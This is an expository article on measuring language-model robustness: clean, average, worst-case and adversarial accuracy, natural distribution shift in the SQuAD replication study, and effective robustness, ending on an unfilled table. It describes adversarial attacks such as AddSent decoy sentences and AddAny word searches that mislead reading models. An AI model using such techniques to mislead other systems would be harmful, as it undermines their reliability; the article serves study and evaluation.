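# Robust Accuracy of Language Models under Distribution Shift and Adversarial Attack

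## What robust accuracy measures and how it differs from clean accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of questions a language model answers correctly when the questions differ in some way from those in a standard benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Clean accuracy is the share it answers correctly on the unmodified benchmark, which developers commonly report as a measure of the model's quality. Accuracy often falls when the text comes from a different source, when someone rewords the questions, or when someone searches for wordings on which the model fails. The size of the drop varies a great deal, and a model that stays accurate under one kind of change may do badly under another.

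Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "robustness". In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) say the lack of standard definitions makes studies harder to compare. Their own working definition covers accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness under conditions ranging from typing errors to deliberate manipulation. Something that broad is hard to quantify. Accuracy is easier to quantify, provided researchers specify which changed inputs the model had to answer.

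### One question in four forms

Take a word problem of the kind found in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 22. A model might meet this problem, or one like it, in four forms:

- The problem as it stands in the test set.
- A similar question from a new source. Someone laying a floor types "got 4 boxes of tiles, 15 in a box, used 41 so far, how many left". Nobody edited the baker's problem to produce this; it comes from a different writer with a different purpose. A difference between separately collected data sets, with no editing of existing examples, is a natural shift.
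- A random paraphrase, such as "After filling 6 trays with 12 rolls apiece, a baker sells 50 of them. How many remain?"
- A paraphrase that an attacker picked. The attacker writes a few hundred versions, runs the model on each and keeps one that it gets wrong, perhaps "Six trays, a dozen rolls to a tray, fifty gone to customers: what is the baker left with?"

The paraphrases of an input belong to its perturbation set, which contains every altered version of that input that a test counts as keeping the task fair. To score the four forms, let c(x) be 1 if the model answers input x correctly and 0 if it does not. The benchmark has N items, x₁ to x_N, and the new source supplies M questions, z₁ to z_M. Let B(xᵢ) be the perturbation set of item xᵢ, here including the original wording, and let a(xᵢ) be the member of that set that a particular attack returns. The four forms give five accuracies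 because one can score a set of paraphrases by its average or by its worst case.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ) |
| Accuracy under natural shift | (1/M) Σⱼ c(zⱼ) |
| Average perturbed accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ [mean of c(x) over all x in B(xᵢ)] |
| Worst-case accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ [minimum of c(x) over all x in B(xᵢ)] |
| Adversarial accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ c(a(xᵢ)) |

Worst-case accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. It cannot exceed average perturbed accuracy, because an item's minimum score across versions is never higher than its mean. For example, if the model misses one wording out of five, the mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. Worst-case accuracy also cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, because any variant the attack returns scores at least the minimum. If the set of versions includes the original wording, worst-case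 accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy either.

Average accuracy on perturbed inputs can be higher or lower than clean accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. The open model Qwen-3 8B scored 47.4% on the original wording of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and an average of 49.9% on the paraphrases. Across all models and benchmarks, the two scores were usually within five points of each other and never differed by more than 7.3 points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that model rankings also stay mostly the same when questions are reworded.

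The weakest-member score, or worst-case accuracy, can fall much further than the average. On GSM8K, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a clean accuracy of 94.0%, an average perturbed accuracy of 89.7% and a worst-case accuracy of 70.0%. Averages hide this drop because gains on some questions offset losses on others. When Faghih and colleagues took the majority verdict over the versions of each question, GPT-4.1 got wrong 1.9% of the questions it had first answered correctly and got right 22.4% of those it had missed. Because it had missed few questions to begin with, this amounted to a loss of about 1.8 points and a gain of about 1.3 on the whole benchmark, and its overall score fell by 0.4 points.

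Robust accuracy also differs from consistency because it counts only correct answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of the baker's problem is perfectly consistent, but its robust accuracy on that problem is zero.

### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

An attack searches the perturbation set for a variant that the model gets wrong. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that item, but if it finds none, the search may have missed one that exists. Adversarial accuracy can therefore overestimate worst-case accuracy but not underestimate it, and the overestimate will be large if the attack is weak enough.

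The study of such attacks first grew large in image classification, where *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguished three quantities. Expected risk is the average loss over ordinary inputs. Adversarial risk is the average, over inputs, of the largest loss anywhere in a small neighbourhood of each one. The third quantity is the average loss on the inputs that one specific attack produces. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, these equal one minus clean, worst-case and adversarial accuracy, respectively. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the second and third quantities the model's obscurity to that attack, meaning the failures that the attack does not find.

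Many attacks on image models follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. A defence can accidentally hide the model's errors from these attacks by flattening or scrambling the gradient, without correcting the errors. Uesato and colleagues retested several published defences using gradients estimated from the model's outputs on randomly altered images. One defence that had shown 75% accuracy under attack on a set of small photographs fell below 10%, and another fell from 75% to zero. A year later, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence, and attributed much of the problem to the difficulty of evaluating defences.

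Trying every variant of a text, which would make searching unnecessary, quickly becomes infeasible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace each word of a film review with any of a few similar words, and tested whether a model could still tell positive reviews from negative ones. The median review then has 10³¹ versions. One substitution is sometimes enough to cause an error. A normally trained model correctly classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

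Jia and colleagues could not compute worst-case accuracy, so they bounded it from above and below. The upper bound is the model's accuracy under an attack that keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly mutates and combines them. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of reviews for which a method called interval bound propagation proves that the model gives the right label under every combination of permitted substitutions. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers. For each number, the method takes the smallest and largest value that any permitted substitute would give, then works out, layer by layer, how small or large every later quantity could become. A review is certified if even the least favourable output in the final range gives the right label. The ranges are usually wider than real substitutions can produce, so the method fails to certify some reviews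 on which the model is robust.

The gap between the two bounds varies by model. For a convolutional network (a simple design by present standards) with ordinary training, accuracy was 7.9% under attack, and the proof method certified 0.1%. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 35.2% but certified accuracy only to 0.3%, so the true worst-case accuracy could lie anywhere between those figures. Training the network to optimise the provable bound gave 75.0% under attack and 74.2% certified. That network had a clean accuracy of 81%, against 89% for the ordinary one, so anyone choosing between them on clean accuracy would have picked the model with a worst-case accuracy below 8%.

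Guarantees of this kind need a complete list of perturbations, and nobody can list all fair paraphrases of a question. The GPT-4.1 figure of 70.0% is exact for the paraphrases that Faghih and colleagues generated, an average of 8.4 per question, but it is an overestimate for paraphrases in general. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many tasks, scores each model by its worst result over mild edits such as misspellings and changes of capitalisation. It leaves out adversarial search because that would take many queries to each model, each depending on the answers to earlier ones.

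### How failures on variants add up

Part of the gap between average and worst-case accuracy comes from how the two are calculated. Suppose every item has five variants, and the model answers 95% of the items correctly under each variant. Average accuracy is then 95%, but worst-case accuracy depends on whether the 5% of items it gets wrong are the same under every variant.

Consistent failures and scattered failures give different worst-case accuracies, even when a model scores 95% on each of five variants of a test set. Worst-case accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model answers all five of its variants correctly. If the model fails on the same items in every variant, it fails one item in twenty, and worst-case accuracy is 95%. If it never fails more than one variant of the same item, the failures cover 5 × 5% = 25% of the items, and worst-case accuracy is 75%. If failures on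 the variants of an item are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, which is the independence baseline.

A model at the upper end lacks some knowledge or method, so it fails certain problems in every wording and solves the rest in every wording. At the lower end, each failure is specific to one wording of one problem. The model fails the baker's problem because of an odd verb and another problem because of a reordered clause, but it would have solved either one in any of the other four versions. The two models have the same score on each variant, so no test with one wording per question can tell them apart.

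Under independence, few items fail on more than one variant when the failure rate is 5%, so the baseline is close to the bottom of the range. In this case, 20.4% of items fail on exactly one variant and only 2.3% on two or more. The range widens quickly as variants are added.

| Variants per item, each at 95% | Lowest possible worst-case accuracy | Independence baseline | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
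| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

Worst-case scores are not directly comparable between tests that use different numbers of variants. A model whose worst-case accuracy drops to 60% over ten variants may be no more fragile than one that drops to 77% over five.

A score above the baseline does not by itself show resistance to rewording either, because benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and that alone makes failures cluster. Suppose a model never misses half the items and has a 90% chance of answering each variant of the other half correctly. Its average accuracy is 95%, which gives a baseline of 77.4% over five variants. Its worst-case accuracy is higher, at 79.5%, even though chance alone decides each failure within an item. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the baseline is roughly 40% (0.897 raised to the power 8.4), far below the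 observed 70.0%. The rates that Faghih and colleagues publish imply that the model got about 4% of the questions wrong in every wording and about 26% right in some wordings and wrong in others. Its failures therefore do cluster, but its success on about a quarter of the questions still depended on the wording. They ran the models with deterministic decoding, which removes random variation in word choice. Where that variation remains, the same arithmetic applies to repeated-trial metrics, which require the right answer on several runs of one question.

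### Kinds of shift, and what counts as out-of-distribution

Natural shift needs a different vocabulary, because the new questions are not versions of the old ones. Statisticians treat a data set as a sample from a probability distribution over pairs of an input X and its right answer Y. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution when the joint distribution P(X, Y) matches that of the training data, and out-of-distribution when it does not. The mismatch can take several forms:

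- In covariate shift the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same, as when questions start to arrive in lower case and without punctuation.
- In label shift the proportions of the answers change while the inputs that go with each answer look as before, as when a classifier of film reviews moves from a site with half its reviews favourable to one with nine in ten.
- In concept shift the right answer to the same input changes, as when an election gives "Who is the prime minister?" a new answer.

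These definitions assume that the training distribution is known. Restaurant reviews are out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on film reviews, but a modern language model has been trained on restaurant reviews, forum posts, textbooks and quite possibly the benchmark itself. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary as blurry for models trained on this much data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, treats being out-of-distribution as relative to the model, since a data set new to one model may be familiar to another. Outsiders can seldom check what a model was trained on, because developers rarely publish their training data. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives this as one reason for not measuring distribution shift.

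One way around the problem is to train a model on data whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. A model trained only on these stories, character by character, has essentially never seen a misspelled word, so typing errors are clearly out-of-distribution for it, and the experimenters can control the strength of the shift by choosing what share of the words to misspell. However, the model is a toy. For a large model, it is more practical to name a reference, such as the data used for its last round of training or the benchmark that supplied its clean score, and call other sources out-of-distribution relative to that.

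Wide training data also cast doubt on the clean score. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, warn that leakage, the presence of test questions in the training data, affects robustness tests of such models generally. If a model has memorised a benchmark, its clean accuracy is inflated, and its lower score on reworded questions then looks like a loss of skill. There is little evidence that memorisation explains paraphrase effects. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* finds that more models do better on the original wording than on paraphrases when the benchmark is older and has had longer to leak, but the correlation (−0.33) is not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues add that memorisation cannot explain why models so often get a paraphrase right after missing the original.

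### Three readings of a drop

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark and 80% on questions from a new source. The ten-point drop could mean that the new questions are harder for everyone, that some of the new answer keys are wrong, or that the model is fragile.

Harder questions would lower people's scores too, so the most direct check is to compare the model's accuracy with human accuracy on both sets. Without human scores, one can compare the model with other models. Effective robustness is based on this idea and measures how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

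Wrong labels lower a model's score even when its answers are correct. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the model never matches a wrong label, a model that is right 90% of the time will score 81%. Nearly all of the drop would then come from errors in preparing the data.

A model is usually fragile because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Kumar and Mishra give the example of models that must judge whether one sentence contradicts another and learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the text contains "no" or "never". This shortcut works until the text comes from writers who use those words differently.

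Statistical methods can partly separate the causes of a drop in performance. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) starts from the standard split of a change in average loss into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) further divides the part due to different inputs, separating examples that are harder but common in the training data from examples that are rare or absent there. Only poor performance on the rare or absent examples looks much like fragility. However, the method was demonstrated on tables and images, and it requires knowing what was common in training, which outsiders don't know for a large language model.

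Perturbation tests mostly avoid making questions harder, since a fair paraphrase of the baker's problem is about as hard for a person as the original. The greater risk is that a paraphrase changes the question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues had a model write the paraphrases, then discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks for changed meaning. Human annotators who looked at a sample agreed with the automatic verdict for 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. If the other 7.6% of paraphrases do change the meaning and are scattered at random, nearly half of the questions have at least one among their average of 8.4 paraphrases. Not every such change affects the answer, and when Faghih and colleagues required two models to approve each paraphrase, agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7% and a substantial gap between best-case and worst-case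 accuracy remained. Most of the fall from 94.0% to 70.0% is therefore probably real, though faulty paraphrases may account for some of it.

The danger is greater with an attacker, because a search for wordings that the model gets "wrong" will also find wordings whose right answer has changed. For this reason, Jia and colleagues limited substitutions to close neighbours of the original word. When they tried grouping words by chains of similarity, so that a neighbour's neighbour also counted as equivalent, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A human check on an attack therefore has to cover the variants that the attack selected, because a random sample from the perturbation set will include fewer whose right answer has changed.

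## Reading comprehension models on new text sources and under attack

Between 2016 and 2020, many research groups competed on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a stretch of words in the paragraph, and a model only has to mark where that stretch begins and ends. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 models from the public SQuAD leaderboard on text from new sources and under an attack. The best were versions of BERT and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019 that developers then trained on SQuAD. None of the models could hold a conversation. The experiment is still useful despite the models' age because it held so much constant and tested the same models under both natural shift and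 an attack.

The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the words the model marks that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model marks. If the answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model marks "Denver Broncos in 1998", precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. Exact match, a stricter score, gives this answer zero. With F1, c(x) in the earlier formulas can take any value from 0 to 1, and the formulas otherwise stay the same.

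### Four test sets from one pipeline

Earlier studies had tested SQuAD models on other question-answering data sets, but those differed from SQuAD in many ways, including who wrote the questions and how. Even people's scores differ by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a set based on news articles. A model's drop in score from one to the other is therefore weak evidence of how the change in text affects it.

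Miller and colleagues repeated the original procedure, partly with the original code, on four bodies of text:

| Source | Texts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles not used in SQuAD, as they stood in mid-2016 | 48 | 7,938 |
| New York Times articles from 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

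They selected passages whose lengths matched those in SQuAD. Crowdworkers then wrote up to five questions per passage, and at least two other workers answered each one. The instructions, interface, worker qualifications and time allowed were the same as in 2016, and pay rose only with inflation. The two differences were that the platform the SQuAD team had used to reach workers no longer existed, and that each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

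The new Wikipedia set controls for such details. Its text comes from the same source as SQuAD's, so a change of source cannot explain any drop on it. The average drop was 1.5 F1 points.

### Three gaps in one drop

A model's score can fall on a new test set for three reasons, which Miller and colleagues separate with an identity. Let S be the original test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new set and its distribution. L is the model's average loss, which one can take here as one minus F1. Then

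L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Researchers keep the ideas that scored well on S and drop the others, so after four years of competition the remaining models may suit S better than fresh questions from the same source. The second bracket, the distribution gap, is the effect of changing the source. The third is the generalization gap, which comes from random variation in sampling S′. This gap is small with thousands of questions, and the 95% confidence intervals on the new Wikipedia set average ±0.6 F1 points.

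D′ is nearly the same as D for the new Wikipedia set, so the adaptivity gap is the most likely cause of any drop. When new scores are plotted against old ones, the points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.92. If researchers had overfitted the test set, the plot would flatten towards the top, because the later, higher-scoring models should have gained little on the new questions.

A slope below 1 means that the best models lost a little more. XLNet fell from 95.1 to 92.3, a drop of 2.7 points before rounding, while an early model called BiDAF fell by 0.7. Three of the researchers practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their average also fell by 2.7 points, from 95.1 to 92.4. They had not been selected for their scores on SQuAD, so slightly worse new questions or answer keys are a likelier cause than mild overfitting. When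 the researchers removed faulty questions and answers by hand, the models gained 0.86 points on average.

### Newspapers, forum posts and product reviews

The other three test sets use text from different sources. The models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The human average fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the same sets.

The human scores show that the drop does not come entirely from a higher Bayes error rate, the lowest error any reader could achieve given a test's ambiguous questions and mistaken answer keys. The models compare even less favourably with people when the new Wikipedia questions serve as a control. People lost about as much on those questions as on Reddit or Amazon, so the change of source barely affected their scores, but it lowered the models' scores by roughly 12 points on Reddit and 16 on Amazon.

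Measured by exact match, the three people lost about 9 points on both Reddit and Amazon. Informal text probably makes it harder to guess exactly which words the answer key includes, and F1 penalizes such errors only lightly. The models still lost more than twice as much on average, 20.0 points on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon.

Miller and colleagues then looked for properties of the questions that might account for the drops. Their method was to reweight each model's SQuAD scores. Suppose a model scores 100 on questions whose answer is a noun phrase and 75 on questions whose answer is a place. On a test with equal numbers of each it scores 87.5, and on a test with 30% noun phrases and 70% places it should score 82.5. In general the predicted score is Σₖ qₖsₖ, where sₖ is the model's score on category k in SQuAD and qₖ is the share of that category in the new set. They tried several ways of sorting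 the questions:

- Answer type (person, number, place and so on) predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, where the actual loss was 14.0.
- Syntactic divergence, a measure of how differently the question and the answering sentence are built, predicted a loss of 1.9 points there.
- The reasoning required predicted almost no loss. The researchers labelled 192 questions from each set by hand, and did find differences. About 20% of the Reddit questions needed world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's, against 8% in SQuAD.

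Small differences in the number of words or sentences per passage did not explain the drops either, nor did bad data. Removing the faulty questions found in a hand check of 1,839 Amazon questions changed the average model score by less than a tenth of a point.

Reweighting can only account for a change in the mix of questions. Because it failed, the models must have done worse within each category. A question asking for a number, for example, was harder for them when the passage was a product review. The models' performance dropped less on questions where all the human answerers had given the same answer, which are presumably the clearer ones. The study does not explain why performance dropped so little on newspaper text and so much on reviews.

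Training on more varied data helped in some cases. Miller and colleagues also tested five models from a 2019 competition whose entrants trained on six question-answering data sets, including SQuAD. The best, Delphi, scored 87.7 on Amazon, higher than any model trained on SQuAD alone but below the human score of 92.1. Several of the others did about as well as expected from their SQuAD scores, so they had little or no effective robustness.

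### An attack with added sentences

The study used a three-year-old attack from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). Jia and Liang wanted to alter SQuAD passages without changing the right answers. Machine paraphrasing was too unreliable at the time, so they left the original text unchanged and added a sentence at the end that resembles the question but does not answer it. One passage says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for that quarterback's name. BiDAF answered correctly from the original passage, but answered "Jeff Dean" after they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

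Their main procedure, AddSent, makes such sentences in four steps. The question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" shows how they work:

1. Swap key words for opposites or near neighbours. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so the new sentence will be about something else.
2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the true one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
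3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three more discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

This leaves up to five sentences per question. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the lowest score, which is the exact worst-case score for this very small perturbation set. AddOneSent adds one of the sentences at random, without querying the model, so it estimates the average perturbed score on the same set.

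The 16 models that Jia and Liang tested averaged 75.4 F1 on the original passages, 46.6 under AddOneSent and 36.4 under AddSent. Adding a misleading sentence caused roughly three quarters of the drop under AddSent, and choosing the worst such sentence caused the rest.

Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent but only to 89.2 under AddOneSent. Much of the larger drop comes from taking the minimum score across versions of a passage. Separate groups of workers saw each version, and with up to five groups, there is a fair chance that one will make a mistake regardless of what the added sentence says. The errors support this reading. When people answered the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly, they took their answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

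Jia and Liang also read 100 passages on which AddSent had made BiDAF answer incorrectly. They found only one whose added sentence could count as an answer, because the procedure had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

They describe the weakness as overstability. The reading models were not sensitive enough to differences that mattered, whereas an image classifier that fails when a few pixels change is too sensitive to differences that don't. The reading models treated a sentence that shared many words with the question as one that answered it. This shortcut works on ordinary SQuAD passages because they seldom contain a decoy.

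Training BiDAF on an attack gave it little protection against a modified version of that attack. Jia and Liang added unedited AddSent sentences to the model's training data, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used a different list of false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the ordinary one. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the original false answers, such as "Jeff Dean". *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) instead trained on alterations computed from the gradient. This improved ordinary test scores but did not protect against AddSent or AddOneSent.

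### How well the clean score predicts the others

Miller and colleagues had scores for enough models to check whether a better SQuAD score went with a better score on the new sets. For each new set, they fitted a straight line to the models' scores on it and on SQuAD. The slope is the number of points on the new set that go with one extra point on SQuAD. R² is the share of the variation between models on the new set that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 would mean that a model's SQuAD score completely determined its score on the new set.

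| Test | Average F1 drop | Slope | R² | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | about 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| AddOneSent | 26 | 1.48 | 0.79 | not published |
| AddSent | 35 | 1.51 | about 0.73 | 0.82 |

(The average drops for the two attacks come from the published scores of 93 models.)

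Models that scored higher on SQuAD also scored higher on the new text sources and under attack. The slope of 1.36 for Amazon might also suggest that the gap between SQuAD and Amazon scores narrowed as models improved. BiDAF scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 21.0 points lower on Amazon, while a large BERT model scored 92.7 on SQuAD and dropped 11.9 points.

But a straight line fitted to percentages treats every percentage point as equal, even though points are harder to gain near the top. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them. The probit scale accounts for this by replacing a score p with Φ⁻¹(p), the position on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. A score of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% is nearly three times as long as the step from 50%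 to 55%.

On this scale, BiDAF falls from 0.75 to 0.16 on Amazon and the BERT model falls from 1.45 to 0.87, nearly identical drops of 0.59 and 0.58. The slope for the whole group is 0.95, so by this measure the better models were not catching up. They lost fewer points mainly because they started with fewer errors for the shift to multiply. Human performance fell by only 0.24. The line also fits better on this scale for Reddit, Amazon and AddSent, which is a reason to prefer the scale when scores cover a wide range.

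### Whether the edit or the attacker loosens the relation

The clean score predicts performance under attack less well than it predicts performance on new sources. Unlike a natural shift, AddSent edits the passages and chooses the edits that do the most harm to each model. AddOneSent edits the passages without choosing the most harmful edits, which helps separate the two effects. R² is 0.89 on Amazon, 0.79 under AddOneSent and about 0.73 under AddSent, so most of the drop seems to come with the editing.

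The individual scores show the same pattern. A typical model lies about 3 F1 points from the line on Amazon, 5 under AddOneSent and 6 under AddSent. Selecting the added sentence separately for each model, as AddSent does, also barely changes which models do well. Of the 93 models, none moves by more than 10 places between the AddOneSent and AddSent rankings, whereas one model, Smarnet, rises 38 places between the SQuAD and AddSent rankings. Some of the agreement between the two attacks arises because they draw on the same sentences.

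Another possible explanation is that the relation weakens whenever scores drop a lot, whatever the cause. Consistent with this, R² in the table falls with every increase in the average drop. The probit fits are at least partly evidence against it. Between the New York Times and Amazon, the average drop grows from 3.8 to 17.4 points, but R² on the probit scale falls only from 0.96 to 0.94. Under AddSent it is 0.82. A probit fit for AddOneSent would help test this explanation further, but Miller and colleagues do not give one.

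By exact match, the contrast between the new text sources and the attacks is clear only when XLNet is excluded. With all models included, R² is 0.83 on the New York Times, 0.82 on Reddit and 0.85 on Amazon, not far above the 0.80 for AddOneSent and 0.74 for AddSent. Much of the scatter on the three new sources comes from XLNet, whose exact match falls from 89.9 on SQuAD to 50.9 on the New York Times. Its F1 falls only from 95.1 to 84.4, so it probably found the right place in the text but marked the wrong boundaries. Without XLNet, the published scores give an R² of about 0.97 on the New York Times, 0.91 on Reddit and 0.87 on Amazon.

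XLNet also shows that robustness to new text sources can be a poor guide to robustness under attack. A variant called XLNet-123 had nearly the same F1 as XLNet on SQuAD (94.9), but it scored higher than XLNet on New York Times text (92.8 versus 84.4) and lower under the AddSent attack (68.9 versus 76.5).

Leaked questions could have distorted the attack results as well. The attacks use passages from SQuAD's public development set, and three of the models had trained on that set. All three did better under AddSent than their SQuAD scores predict. Together they account for only about 8% of the scatter around the line, and removing them does not improve the fit.

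A larger reservation is that AddSent lets the attacker choose among at most five sentences. Jia and Liang's other attack, AddAny, assembles ten words in any order, regardless of grammar, and can query the model thousands of times to find a harmful combination. It cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. The word strings it found were much more specific to their target model than the AddSent sentences. Strings that reduced one version of BiDAF to 4.8 left another model, Match-LSTM, at 58.4, compared with 71.4 on clean passages. Miller and colleagues did not run AddAny on their larger group of models, so the finding that the edit matters more than the attacker's choice holds for a choice among five sentences and may well fail for an attacker who can search freely.

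## Which training methods made 350 question-answering models more robust

In the models that Miller and colleagues tested, SQuAD scores largely predicted scores on newspaper articles, forum posts and product reviews. A training method that raises a model's score on product reviews may therefore just have made it better at answering questions in general. Showing that the method adds robustness requires comparing the model with others that score equally well on SQuAD.

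Taori, Dave and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2020, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the reference test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with reference accuracy x. To find β, they plot many ordinary models and fit a line. The points lie on a straight line only after rescaling, for which they use logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, much as the probit scale does. The baseline is then

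β(x) = logit⁻¹(w · logit(x) + b)

with w and b taken from the fit.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2 is a newer test set whose makers repeated the original procedure. For example, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896 for this pair. Suppose models A and B both score 69% on ImageNetV2, but A scores 75% on ImageNet and B 80%.

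- For B, logit(0.80) is 1.386, and 0.9225 × 1.386 − 0.4896 = 0.789, which converts back to 68.8%. Its effective robustness is 0.2 points.
- For A, logit(0.75) is 1.099, and the same steps give 62.8%. Its effective robustness is 6.2 points.

Researchers care about A because its training did something that ordinary training does not, and that might also help a more accurate model. Someone who only needs to label ImageNetV2 photographs has no reason to prefer A.

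Effective robustness, ρ, can also rise when a method lowers both accuracies but lowers the reference accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), the change in shifted accuracy when the method turns model f into f′. A useful method makes both ρ and τ positive.

### What helped image classifiers

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Of these models, 86 came from methods meant to increase robustness, such as adversarial training and special ways of altering the training images. On natural shifts, most of these 86 stayed close to the line that predicts a model's accuracy under shift from its standard accuracy. The line fitted very well, with an R² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet, a set of household and other objects in varied scenes.

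Training on much more data sometimes helped. On ImageNetV2 and similar sets, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5. But a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23. Even in the best case on ImageNetV2, the drop from the reference score only shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5.

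Adversarial training did have some effect on two sets of video frames, where a model gets credit only if it labels every one of several nearly identical frames correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the ordinary models still scored higher on the shifted frames. ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, is a clearer exception. One adversarially trained model gained on both measures there, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

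Despite these exceptions, resistance to a gradient attack was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 across models (correlation of −0.05).

### The question-answering experiment

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied this method to text. They tested more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. SQuAD was the reference data set, and the 15 others included the four that Miller and colleagues had built, plus sets of questions from school exams and questions about film plots, medical articles, trivia and news.

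Differences in difficulty between these sets and SQuAD affect effective robustness less than they affect the raw drop in performance, because extra difficulty shared equally by all models also lowers the baseline.

The models had all learned from large amounts of text before being adapted to answer SQuAD questions, but the method of adaptation varied. The baseline method adds a new output layer to mark where the answer begins and ends, then updates every parameter in the model by training on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues fitted their trend to models adapted in this way and compared the other models with that trend.

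| Method of adaptation | What changes in the model | Position relative to the trend |
|---|---|---|
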